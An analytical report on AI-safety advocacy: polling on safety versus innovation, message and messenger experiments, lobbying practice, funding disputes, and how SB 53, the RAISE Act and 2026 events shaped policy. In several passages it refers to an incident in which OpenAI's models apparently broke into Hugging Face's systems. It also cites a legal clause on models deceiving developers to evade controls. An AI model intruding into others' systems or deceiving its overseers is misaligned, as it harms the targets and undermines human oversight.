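When people had to choose between safety and innovation, about 60 per cent chose safety. Their preferences for government over firms, and for international over national rules, were about a quarter as strong.

| Country | Safety or innovation? | Government or firms? | International or national? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
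| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| China | Leans towards safety, but not significantly | Government | National |

Lundgren and Tallberg report a preference for safety in all seven countries, but the Chinese result has a P value of 0.072, so it might be due to chance. People on the left and right had similar preferences, which is encouraging for campaigners who want support from both.

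The last column shows that public support for international rules was weakest in the United States and China, the two countries whose agreement matters most for a treaty. American campaigners may do better by talking about safety first and then introducing an international agreement as a way to achieve it. Across the seven countries, people supported international rules more strongly for war than for work or policing, so that argument may be easiest to make about military AI.

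"Safety" also had a fairly ordinary meaning in this experiment. Before choosing, participants read about the benefits and risks of AI at work, in policing and in war, but not about superintelligence. The results are evidence of a general demand for protection, but they don't show how many people would accept a pause or a ban, especially one that delayed a new medicine or cost them money.

People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly. Lundgren and Tallberg measured these perceptions but didn't change them, so their results don't show whether campaigners could increase support for limits by making AI seem riskier. People who already dislike new technology might both see more risk and want more safety, whatever campaigners tell them.

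### What the experiments leave out

Most of these results are based on what people said they thought or would do. Only Battiston and colleagues gave participants a chance to act, and few took it. Participants also read the messages in a single sitting, without hearing from an opponent. In an actual campaign, people may hear a warning many times, and then hear the president call it a hoax or a company promise that AI will cure diseases. A message that did well in these experiments could do badly once opponents respond to it.

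Organisations with a position to defend carried out two of the four main studies. FrameWorks tested messages about bias for advocates who work on bias. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote both the winning and the losing messages. They take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious wish to see messages about it fail, but they had concluded from psychology and earlier polling that those messages would. A fairer test would have supporters of each theme write their own best messages.

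The samples also leave out most of the world. The ranking test and FrameWorks' research covered only Americans, and Battiston and colleagues surveyed three rich countries. Lundgren and Tallberg included Brazil, China, India and South Africa, but they tested rules there rather than messages. Campaigners who want to persuade voters in Nigeria or Indonesia therefore have little evidence to guide them. All four studies relied on online participants, who may differ from people who rarely use the internet.

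None of these experiments tested legislators or diplomats. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else but favoured government rules more strongly. Legislators are probably more like that group than like the average voter. Yet many British parliamentarians have signed a statement that mentions extinction, the theme that ranked last with the American public. They usually had more than a few seconds to consider it, and many had met someone who could answer their questions.

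#### Opinion has moved since the fieldwork

The fieldwork for all four studies ended before the events of mid-2026, and American opinion was already changing. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes a Chapman University survey from that spring in which fears about AI entered the top ten for the first time. Fear that AI would harm the political process ranked third, and fear that it would hurt the economy ranked seventh. Neither fear is about extinction, but AI no longer looks like a low-salience issue.

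Fear of extinction has grown too. In 2023, 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. A message about extinction may therefore have a larger audience than it did three years ago, but liberals account for the growth.

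A poll of 2,064 American adults for Politico, taken between 13 and 15 September, found a smaller gap between left and right. Overall, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The figures in Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) add up to 61 per cent on the right and 72 per cent on the left. Of all respondents, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development, while 31 per cent wanted it to continue. The heads of several AI companies had called for slower development days earlier, so some of this concern may fade.

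The Hugging Face attack could also change how well particular messages work. Trippenbach and colleagues argued that news of teenagers' suicides moves people because they can easily remember a real case and imagine it in their own family, whereas an AI takeover has no precedent. Campaigners can now describe a real, though limited, loss of control. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends putting the attack between present harms and future catastrophe. The ranking from October 2025 may therefore underestimate how strongly Americans would respond to a warning about loss of control today.

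## Whom do politicians and communities believe, and why?

In surveys, Americans trust independent scientists on AI more than they trust Congress or the heads of AI companies. But in a large experiment, changing the speaker while keeping the message the same made almost no difference to how persuasive it was, so a warning may not be more persuasive just because a scientist delivers it. Trust may matter more at other moments, such as when a legislator decides whether to accept a meeting or an opponent asks who paid for the campaign.

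### Seven kinds of messenger

The table applies the three parts of trust (competence, honesty and goodwill) to the people who most often speak about AI. The entries are inferences from each group's position, not survey results.

| Messenger | Competence | Honesty | Goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scientists | Know how AI works, but may know little about law | Usually have no product to sell | Listeners may doubt that scientists share their values |
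| Company leaders | Know about systems the public hasn't seen | May gain if investors think their products are powerful | Profit from the technology they warn about |
| Employees who resign | Saw decisions from inside, though often only some of them | Giving up pay or shares suggests they mean it | May hold a grudge |
| Campaigners | Varies with their grasp of the details | Already committed to a conclusion | Depends partly on who funds them |
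| Clergy | Know ethics and their communities better than software | Rarely have money at stake | Strong among believers, weaker outside |
| Unions | Know how employers use AI at work | Open about whom they represent | Strong towards members |
| Affected people | Know the harm, but not how common it is | Hard to accuse of inventing it | Often want to spare others |

Scientists' main weakness with the public is not competence. In February 2025, Walter, Ophir and colleagues asked 1,716 Americans to rate AI scientists and scientists in general from 1 to 5 (*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, 2025).

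| Rating | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 0.26 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 0.59 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 0.52 |

Some respondents may have pictured engineers at AI companies, so a campaigner might do better to introduce Yoshua Bengio as an independent scientist than as an AI scientist. AI scientists do have the advantage of a less partisan reputation. On the full set of questions, liberals rated them only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists in 2023.

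Independent experts also came top in two polls about who should make decisions on AI. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 54 per cent trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some", ahead of state governments (41) and Congress (36). Only 13 per cent trusted AI company chiefs "a lot", and 34 per cent didn't trust them at all. But Fathom (2025) found that 50 per cent trusted technology companies to govern AI, against 56 per cent for independent experts and 35 per cent for the federal government. Trust in companies seems to depend on whether a pollster asks about the firm or the person who runs it, and perhaps on the year, since Gallup (2026) reports that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly has fallen.

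When asked whose judgement on regulation they trusted more, 34 per cent of the public chose their member of Congress, 26 per cent chose an AI chief executive, and 40 per cent weren't sure. Those who use AI several times a day, 18 per cent of the public, favoured the chief executive by 44 per cent to 34.

People who know more about AI aren't necessarily more trusting of those who advise on its safety. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults published by the Future of Life Institute, tested what people knew about AI's current abilities and asked whom they trusted on AI safety. University researchers were among the most trusted, but a fifth of respondents trusted nobody, including 26 per cent of the best informed. The least informed trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted researchers.

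These polls provide little evidence about trust in clergy. Only 7 per cent of respondents to the Washington AI Network's poll would accept AI replacing clergy, which suggests that people value having a human in that role but doesn't show that they would believe what clergy say about loss of control over AI.

### Changing the speaker or changing the evidence

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In dial tests, participants turned a dial while listening to show how they felt about each passage.

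In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, participants were told that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. This time, both conservatives and liberals found catastrophic risk plausible.

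The test can't show whether conservatives distrust technology executives, because the scripts differed in both speaker and evidence. The first contained an opinion, while the second described an event. Conservatives may have had nothing against Musk and simply wanted proof. A better test would have had Altman describe the attack to one group and a stranger describe it to another.

Engagious's second script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people "dumber" with one that AI is dehumanising. Engagious gave no sample sizes or dial scores, and focus groups are too small and unrepresentative to measure how many voters would change their minds. They are better at showing why a message fails. For instance, the "dumber" claim failed because people who used AI didn't think it had made them dumber.

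*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) used a controlled comparison, which Engagious did not. The study randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read nothing or one of four short texts about AI and the environment, each either positive or negative and from either a scientist or a journalist.

Brodeur and colleagues found that the negative text lowered people's belief that AI would help the environment by 30 points when it came from a journalist and 28 when it came from a scientist, on a scale from −100 to 100. The messenger clearly affected only one of the outcomes they compared, people's preference for a fridge with AI, and that difference could easily be chance. They also cite an earlier experiment on home heating, in which four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness did about equally well.

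However, a scientist and a journalist are fairly similar messengers. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, and neither had an obvious stake in the answer. The experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a company chief, a priest or a laid-off worker, or to a claim about human extinction instead of electricity use. It does suggest that campaigners with a strong fact needn't spend long looking for the ideal person to announce it.

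### Trust in companies and in government

People's trust in institutions may affect which rules they support. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 Americans. The table compares otherwise similar people, one of whom scores one standard deviation higher on a given attitude, and shows how much their support for regulation differs. This difference is also given in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers are spread.

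| Attitude | Support for slowing AI | Support for banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government to regulate AI | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | No clear link |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Seeing AI as risky | +0.49 | +0.59 |

Support for limits on AI is linked far more strongly to seeing AI as risky than to any kind of trust. The result for trust in government depends on the statistical adjustments. Before adjustment, people who said they trusted governments more were less keen to slow AI down (a correlation of −0.28), because they also tended to trust companies and AI itself. Two of the three questions used to measure trust in government were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which is closer to competence than to honesty or goodwill.

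The results are correlations, so they don't show that raising trust in government would raise support for rules. But doubts about government might plausibly weaken that support. In the Engagious groups, some liberals liked the proposed regulations but expected companies to flout them or officials to enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Conservatives preferred specific measures, such as an off-switch, to "more regulation" in general.

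People can distrust government and still want it to act. In early 2026, 65 per cent of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that government had done too little to regulate AI. Campaigners who call every politician corrupt may please these voters but also give them another reason to doubt that a law would work.

### Getting a legislator's attention

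Legislators receive far more requests than they can answer, so a campaigner first has to get them to open the email. In late 2021, the political scientists Schiff and Schiff tested how to do this. Working with an AI think tank, they sent more than 7,300 offices of US state legislators one of several emails, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023).

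In one experiment, legislators received emails containing a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, for the control group, only background on the think tank. Compared with the control group, expert information raised engagement, such as clicking on a link or registering for the webinar, by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent. The researchers judged the two equally effective. A later article, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), describes one story about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error, and another about competition with China. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about economic competition, whatever the legislator's party.

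Every email came from the same think tank, so this experiment also tested the effect of the message, not the sender. Nor does a click show that a legislator believed anything. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites*, a study of fiscal policy, measured beliefs directly and found that legislators' estimates became more accurate after they received expert research. In that respect, they largely resembled the public.

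#### The briefers' rules

Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI has drawn several rules for keeping a legislator's trust after the first email from her 140 introductory meetings with British parliamentarians. The rules are a practitioner's judgement, since nobody has compared her meetings with ones run differently. She also notes that parliamentarians are usually too polite to say when a meeting has wasted their time.

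Her firmest rule is to give every party the same message. If a campaigner tells Labour one thing and the Conservatives another, members will eventually compare what they heard. This need not rule out the tailoring that American groups use when opposing preemption, because a campaigner can choose different examples for different listeners while making the same claims and the same request. Campaigners can check their message by asking whether they would mind if the other party's members were in the room.

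The second rule is to admit what one doesn't know. García Martínez thinks a confident performance makes politicians suspicious because so many people try to influence them. She advises campaigners to say when a question is outside their expertise and how sure they are of each claim, and to thoroughly learn the details a listener would expect them to know. Admitting a gap makes a campaigner seem slightly less competent but more honest.

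Campaigners should also offer a next step, since a politician who leaves a meeting frightened but with nothing to do may move on to a problem they can solve. Campaigners should take time to build a relationship, too. García Martínez was once appalled when her colleague accepted an MP's offer of coffee, even though the queue was long and the meeting was already late. The colleague later explained that someone who rushes through their talking points seems to want only a signature, and García Martínez now accepts the coffee herself.

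Some of this advice is ordinary good manners, and a skilled lobbyist for an AI company could follow all of it, except perhaps the advice to be honest. Following it builds goodwill slowly, which fits Mayer and colleagues' view that goodwill matters more later in a relationship. It also limits how many legislators one adviser can win over.

### Who pays the messenger?

People who learn about a messenger's funding from someone else may reconsider everything the messenger said. A child-safety campaign in California shows that this can happen even after a legal disclosure.

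On 9 January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) publicly announced that it and OpenAI would jointly support a ballot measure called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked activist groups around the country to endorse child-safety proposals. Futurism reports that lawyers working for OpenAI had founded the coalition, and that outside organisers said nobody had told them the company was funding and directing it. The leader of one nonprofit told reporters of having "a very grimy feeling" about it, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*.

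OpenAI (2026) disclosed the connection in a public state filing that January, which listed the coalition's name with the words "sponsored by OpenAI". But a small charity deciding whether to endorse child-safety proposals is unlikely to search state filings first. OpenAI also had a lot at stake. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that joined others in asking OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure, said the measure would limit families' ability to sue and that at least seven families were already suing the company.

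#### The dispute over policy staff

The longest-running argument about money is over philanthropic funding. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI specialists in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy paid the specialists through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical expertise and places them in government for one or two years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. Three senators who led on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

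Critics objected to the funder's priorities and connections. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that a focus on extinction would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought that licensing advanced AI, which some experts funded by Open Philanthropy supported, would protect the few companies able to comply. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. One member of his foundation's staff sat on Anthropic's board, and another was married to its president. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has policy interests.

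Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme doesn't pursue particular policies, select people for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. He said Congress needed such fellows because it lacked its own experts, and that expertise would also help it stand up to corporate lobbyists. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said it also funded people who didn't share its worries about catastrophe. He argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies and spare small ones. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to philanthropy.

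Each side has a point that the other didn't answer well. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said it valued diverse views, but also that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks. The second statement is hard to reconcile with the claim that selection was neutral. The critics showed that fellows had access, but not that any fellow had changed a bill to suit a funder. The companies didn't agree about licensing either. Altman had asked Congress for it, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it looked "like picking winners".

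Disclosure would answer only one of these objections. David Skaggs, a former congressman who once chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted everyone to know where the fellows' money came from, and naming the funder in each fellow's biography could achieve that. Stretton would still object, because he thinks the funder's interest is a problem even when it is disclosed. Congress could meet both objections by paying for its own experts.

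#### The same network, attacked from the right

In 2023, critics mostly feared that the funding would help AI companies and crowd out concern for present harms. Three years later, conservatives accuse much the same network of being hostile to President Trump. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* describes effective altruists and people connected to Anthropic as channelling money to left-of-centre causes. Effective altruists use evidence and reason to decide how to do the most good, and many worry about AI. The Bull Moose Project is a partisan group, and its total combines $5.9 billion already spent with $37.8 billion that donors have only promised.

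In July 2026, Rep. Gooden's office (2026) asked the Justice Department to check whether groups campaigning on AI were properly disclosing money connected to hostile governments. The request itself isn't evidence that they broke any rule.

Alexander Berger is chief executive of Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that philanthropy should pay for AI safety work because governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. Smith asked him about Redwood Research, which had received $36 million from Coefficient and which OpenAI brought in to help analyse the Hugging Face attack. Berger replied that Redwood wouldn't exist without philanthropy.

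That is a good argument for funding from outside the companies, but that funding may soon come from people who got rich working at them. Smith expects Coefficient to be one of the two main channels for new donations if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Berger denies that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation", but that denial will be harder to sustain if Anthropic's staff become major donors, even if they ask for nothing in return.

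### Warnings from people who resist rules

Company leaders face a different accusation, that their actions contradict their warnings. In 2026, dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, wrote in an open letter that the world had a "limited window" to prepare for cyberattacks by AI. They asked governments to pay for better defences, especially for hospitals and water utilities.

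JB Branch of Public Citizen accused technology companies of "staggering and disgusting" hypocrisy because they had fought meaningful regulation for years and now wanted public help with dangers they had created (Common Dreams, *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*). He thought their plan would enrich Silicon Valley without protecting the public.

The charge of hypocrisy fits some signatories better than others. OpenAI's president helped to fund a super PAC that wants to override state AI laws, while Anthropic has funded a group that favours safeguards. The companies' warnings can still be true even if the charge is fair, and Branch didn't dismiss the danger. He argued that if it was serious enough to justify urgent public spending, it also justified binding rules and independent oversight. Campaigners can use this argument to quote the companies'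 warnings without asking anyone to trust the companies.

Employees who resign are more convincing because they have acted on their warnings. García Martínez tells sceptical parliamentarians about safety staff who left OpenAI after losing trust in it. Giving up their jobs shows that they are sincere, though they can still be wrong about what AI will do.

#### Exaggeration and failed predictions

Exaggeration can make both AI's promoters and those who warn about it less credible. Engagious also tested an optimistic script about AI, and participants didn't believe many of its promises about longer lives, abundant food and economic growth. People who hear that AI will cure every disease, or that everyone will be dead in five years, may discount the rest of the speech.

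Forecasts that name a date are especially risky. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines justified their deadline partly with forecasts that AI might be able to spread by itself by about 2027. If that doesn't happen, opponents will quote the date and leave out the "might". Campaigners could protect themselves by giving a range, saying what would change their minds, and explaining why a government should act even if the danger arrives later. This is less dramatic than a countdown, but it lets a legislator repeat the argument years later without embarrassment.

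Correct predictions can also build trust. Berger says Coefficient's early grants on AI risk now look prescient, and the Hugging Face attack gives his claim some support. But he was more likely to mention successful forecasts than failed ones. A published record of all a group's predictions, including the failures, would be better evidence of its judgement.

### Asking communities before the decision

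Both the California coalition and the New Delhi summit invited outside groups after others had written most of the text. The groups could endorse it or complain, but they had little chance to change it. Their complaints show that late consultation causes resentment, but they don't prove that earlier consultation would have produced trust or a better agreement.

Data centres offer a more practical test, because companies have to put them near people. In the Washington AI Network's poll, Americans opposed a local data centre by 47 per cent to 34. No single benefit was enough to change that, but when the pollsters described a full package, including lower electricity bills, 500 local jobs, money for schools and protection of the water supply, 50 per cent were in favour and 24 per cent opposed.

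The poll tested compensation but not consultation, and a company could design the whole package without speaking to residents. The question was also hypothetical, and people who have to live beside a data centre might be harder to satisfy or less willing to believe the promises. In the Engagious groups, both conservative and liberal participants supported giving citizens a stronger say over data centres.

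Sweden's search for a place to bury nuclear waste suggests that giving communities an early say can change outcomes. In the 1980s, local protests stopped test drilling at several sites the industry had chosen. The industry then looked for municipalities willing to be studied. The northern municipalities of Storuman and Malå voted against going further in the 1990s, and the industry withdrew. In 2020 the council of Östhammar, which had a veto, approved a repository. The power to refuse probably made the industry's promises more believable, but Östhammar already had a nuclear power station, so many residents knew the industry or worked in it. A town without those ties might have refused however early the industry had asked.

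Influence doesn't always depend on trust. In 2023, unionised actors won control over their digital copies without having to trust the studios, because they had a contract to negotiate and could stop work. People who are denied a loan by an algorithm, or who live beside a planned data centre, rarely have that kind of leverage unless a law gives it to them.

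## Has advocacy changed policy, or have events done so?

Advocacy groups can list the legislators they met and the laws they supported. But a legislator who met with a group and later voted for an AI law may have been reacting to the Hugging Face attack, or may have agreed with the group from the start. Crediting a campaign with a policy requires evidence for each step from the campaign's message to the policy.

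### Six links between a message and its effect

| Link | What would show it | Evidence on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: officials hear the argument | Hearing transcripts, records of meetings | Good for public hearings; mostly campaigns' own counts for private briefings |
| Changed belief: they come to think differently | Surveys or interviews before and after | Almost none beyond campaigners' impressions |
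| Public commitment: they sign, speak or vote | Published names and voting records | Good, because anyone can check |
| Official text: the idea enters a bill or declaration | Successive drafts, committee analyses | Good in a few cases |
| Binding rule: the text becomes law | Statutes | State laws in California, New York and Illinois; no comparable federal law |
| Compliance: companies change what they do | Incident reports, inspections, court cases | Very little so far |

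The names of ControlAI's British supporters are public, but the claim that its briefings persuaded them is ControlAI's own. Politicians can also commit to something without changing their beliefs. For example, a governor might sign a bill to please voters or to win support for something else.

The 2023 sentence on extinction is a rare example of advocacy that can be traced in an official document. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted it in an analysis of SB 53, a bill on the most powerful AI models, while explaining why experts worry about loss of control. The committee thus gave legislators the warning in writing, but it also told them that experts disagreed considerably about the danger, so the quotation doesn't show that anyone believed it.

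### How to trace influence

Researchers can start by comparing successive drafts of a law with what each group requested in writing. A match is good evidence of influence if only one group made the request, but usually several did. Interviews with officials can help show which group had influence, but officials forget, and they may prefer to credit their constituents or their own judgement.

The hardest part of judging whether advocacy changed a policy is working out what would have happened without it. Researchers can compare similar places with and without a campaign, or check the order of events. For example, a scandal can't be the reason a bill was written if the bill came first, though it may help the bill pass.

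The record should also include failures, which campaigns seldom publicize. In June 2023, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the youth group Encode Justice wrote to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asking him to hold his AI meetings in public. He held nine forums behind closed doors. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) partly blame this secrecy for Congress's failure to pass AI laws. They helped write the letter, so they aren't neutral, but they are describing a request of their own that failed.

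### California's SB 53

In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they help develop it and then lobby for it. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, which state senator Scott Wiener authored.

Wiener had tried to pass a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Encode, Economic Security California Action and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored it. Elon Musk supported it, while Meta and OpenAI opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025).

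Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but agreed that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He appointed a working group of experts, who reported in June 2025. Until then, SB 53 had covered only whistleblowers and a public computing centre. Wiener expanded it in July with provisions that drew on the experts' recommendations, and Encode AI (2025) welcomed the changes.

Legislators then cut much of what the sponsors had supported. The table combines the committee's list of changes with those in the San Francisco Public Press article *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line*.

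| Subject | Earlier version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Large developers must publish and follow them | Kept |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Removed |
| Companies facing the fullest duties | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Theft or alteration of a model's core code | Report it if it could create a safety risk | Report it only if it causes death or injury |
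| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for handling critical risks |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Only the last row shows the law becoming stricter. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, had asked Wiener at a hearing why he had chosen 100, which suggests that a legislator, not a campaign group, prompted the change.

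The other edits are harder to trace. When San Francisco Public Press asked who was behind particular edits, Wiener's staff said they could not answer. His spokesman said that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. Anthropic gave technical help and publicly supported the bill. Wiener also talked to TechNet, an industry group that wanted changes.

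California would probably have passed some law on frontier AI in 2025 even without SB 53's sponsors. Newsom had promised to act, Wiener was committed to the subject, and a leading developer was in favour. But Newsom made that promise and appointed his experts because SB 1047 had reached his desk, so the advocates' strongest claim to influence may be SB 1047, even though it failed.

#### Did the law change what companies do?

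The Hugging Face attack showed how much the cuts mattered. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone, and nobody has reported injuries from that attack. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to evade its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could therefore have argued that the law did not require it to report the attack.

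After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law so that developers would monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could break through other organisations' security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The attack is the obvious reason OpenAI changed its attitude, but there was a law to strengthen because Wiener and the sponsors had already passed one.

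California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November 2026. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, which don't depend on SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Better evidence on SB 53 should come in 2027, when the state's emergency office starts publishing annual summaries of the incidents that developers report.

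### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, which Encode also supported. According to MultiState's *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate*, it would have barred developers from releasing a model that they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones.

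In December, Governor Kathy Hochul crossed out the text of New York's AI bill and replaced it with wording almost identical to California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The California law had been a partial victory for safety advocates, but it now became a way to weaken their New York bill. Industry lobbyists argued that companies needed the same rules in every state.

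The sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, negotiated for about ten days and won back stronger rules on incident reporting. Developers must report within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The agreed amendments dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul signed the bill that month and the amendments on 27 March 2026.

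Gounardes later told San Francisco Public Press that he had felt heavy pressure from venture capitalists, and that well-funded groups had paid for online advertisements and text messages against the bill. The investor Ron Conway, who opposed it, and the trade association Tech:NYC had each recently held a fundraiser for Hochul. The American Prospect reports that the bill's supporters had also held one for her.

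Tech:NYC's requests may not fully explain Hochul's draft. Sources told Transformer that she went further than the association had asked and that it had preferred some of RAISE's original language (*New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*). Other lobbyists may have wanted more, or Hochul may have had her own reasons for matching California.

Illinois made audits compulsory in 2026, after California had dropped the requirement. A group that loses a provision in one state can still get it in another, so judging influence from a single bill is misleading.

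### Autumn 2026 as a test

In September 2026, more American politicians than ever demanded action on AI. Some people credit the incidents and the insiders who spoke out, while others think years of advocacy had prepared politicians to respond. The order of events helps distinguish between these explanations.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16–21 July | Hugging Face reports an intrusion, and OpenAI says its models were responsible |
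| 23 July | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act, based on a draft from June |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 AI company employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 31 August | California's legislature ends its session, having passed two bills on AI auditors |
| 3 September | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announce their bill to ban superintelligence |
| 4 September | The authors of the California, New York and Illinois laws ask AI companies to agree on a pace of development |
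| 8 September | Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic |
| 9 September | Newsom signs the bills on auditors |
| 12 September | Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower development |
| 18 September | Newsom orders faster implementation of the auditor laws |
| 29 September | Semafor reports that Senate talks have stalled; AI company heads sign a voluntary accord with President Trump |
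| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers of Congress |

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had also worked at OpenAI. He wrote in a thread on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030. The thread drew more than 170 million views. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher still at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent.

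#### The case for events

The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that these warnings drew a broader political response than earlier ones by AI company staff, including from legislators who rarely argue about AI. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, counted dozens of members who wanted urgent action, most of them Democrats. People had been leaving AI companies and giving similar warnings for years, but one difference this time was that AI agents had broken into real systems.

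Officials also cited events as their reason for acting. In September, attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to regulate large AI developers. The California Attorney General's office says they did so in light of security incidents at several laboratories and insiders' warnings about the pace of development, and doesn't mention any campaign group.

Some claims about Coxon's influence don't fit the timeline. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits his post with bringing three senators together on one bill, but The Korea Times reports that one of them, the Republican leader John Thune, was already working on the bill in July. Newsom signed the auditor bills the day after Coxon's post, but legislators had already passed them.

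Newsom's order of 18 September is a better candidate. It brought some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing auditors inside AI companies, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. But it mainly sped up existing laws.

#### The case for preparation

The Hugging Face attack did not reach public debate on its own. In mid-August, most participants in Engagious's focus groups had never heard of it. People who could explain the danger, and who had journalists' attention, had to connect the attack with a wider risk.

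According to The Decoder, the advocacy nonprofits Encode and Guidelight AI Standards helped to organise *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which AI company employees asked for a way to slow AI down if necessary. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi thought the letter was easier to sign because it avoided the word "pause" and did not spell out the threat to human existence.

Others then adopted the letter's vocabulary. The three state legislators proposed "Mutually Agreed Pacing" on 4 September. Amodei, who had signed the letter, called his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and OpenAI's Sam Altman repeated the phrase when he agreed. By 23 September, Pakistan's foreign minister was warning the UN Security Council that "pacing" might be misused. This is unusually good evidence that a letter shaped the terms of a debate, though people can use a phrase without committing to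 a policy.

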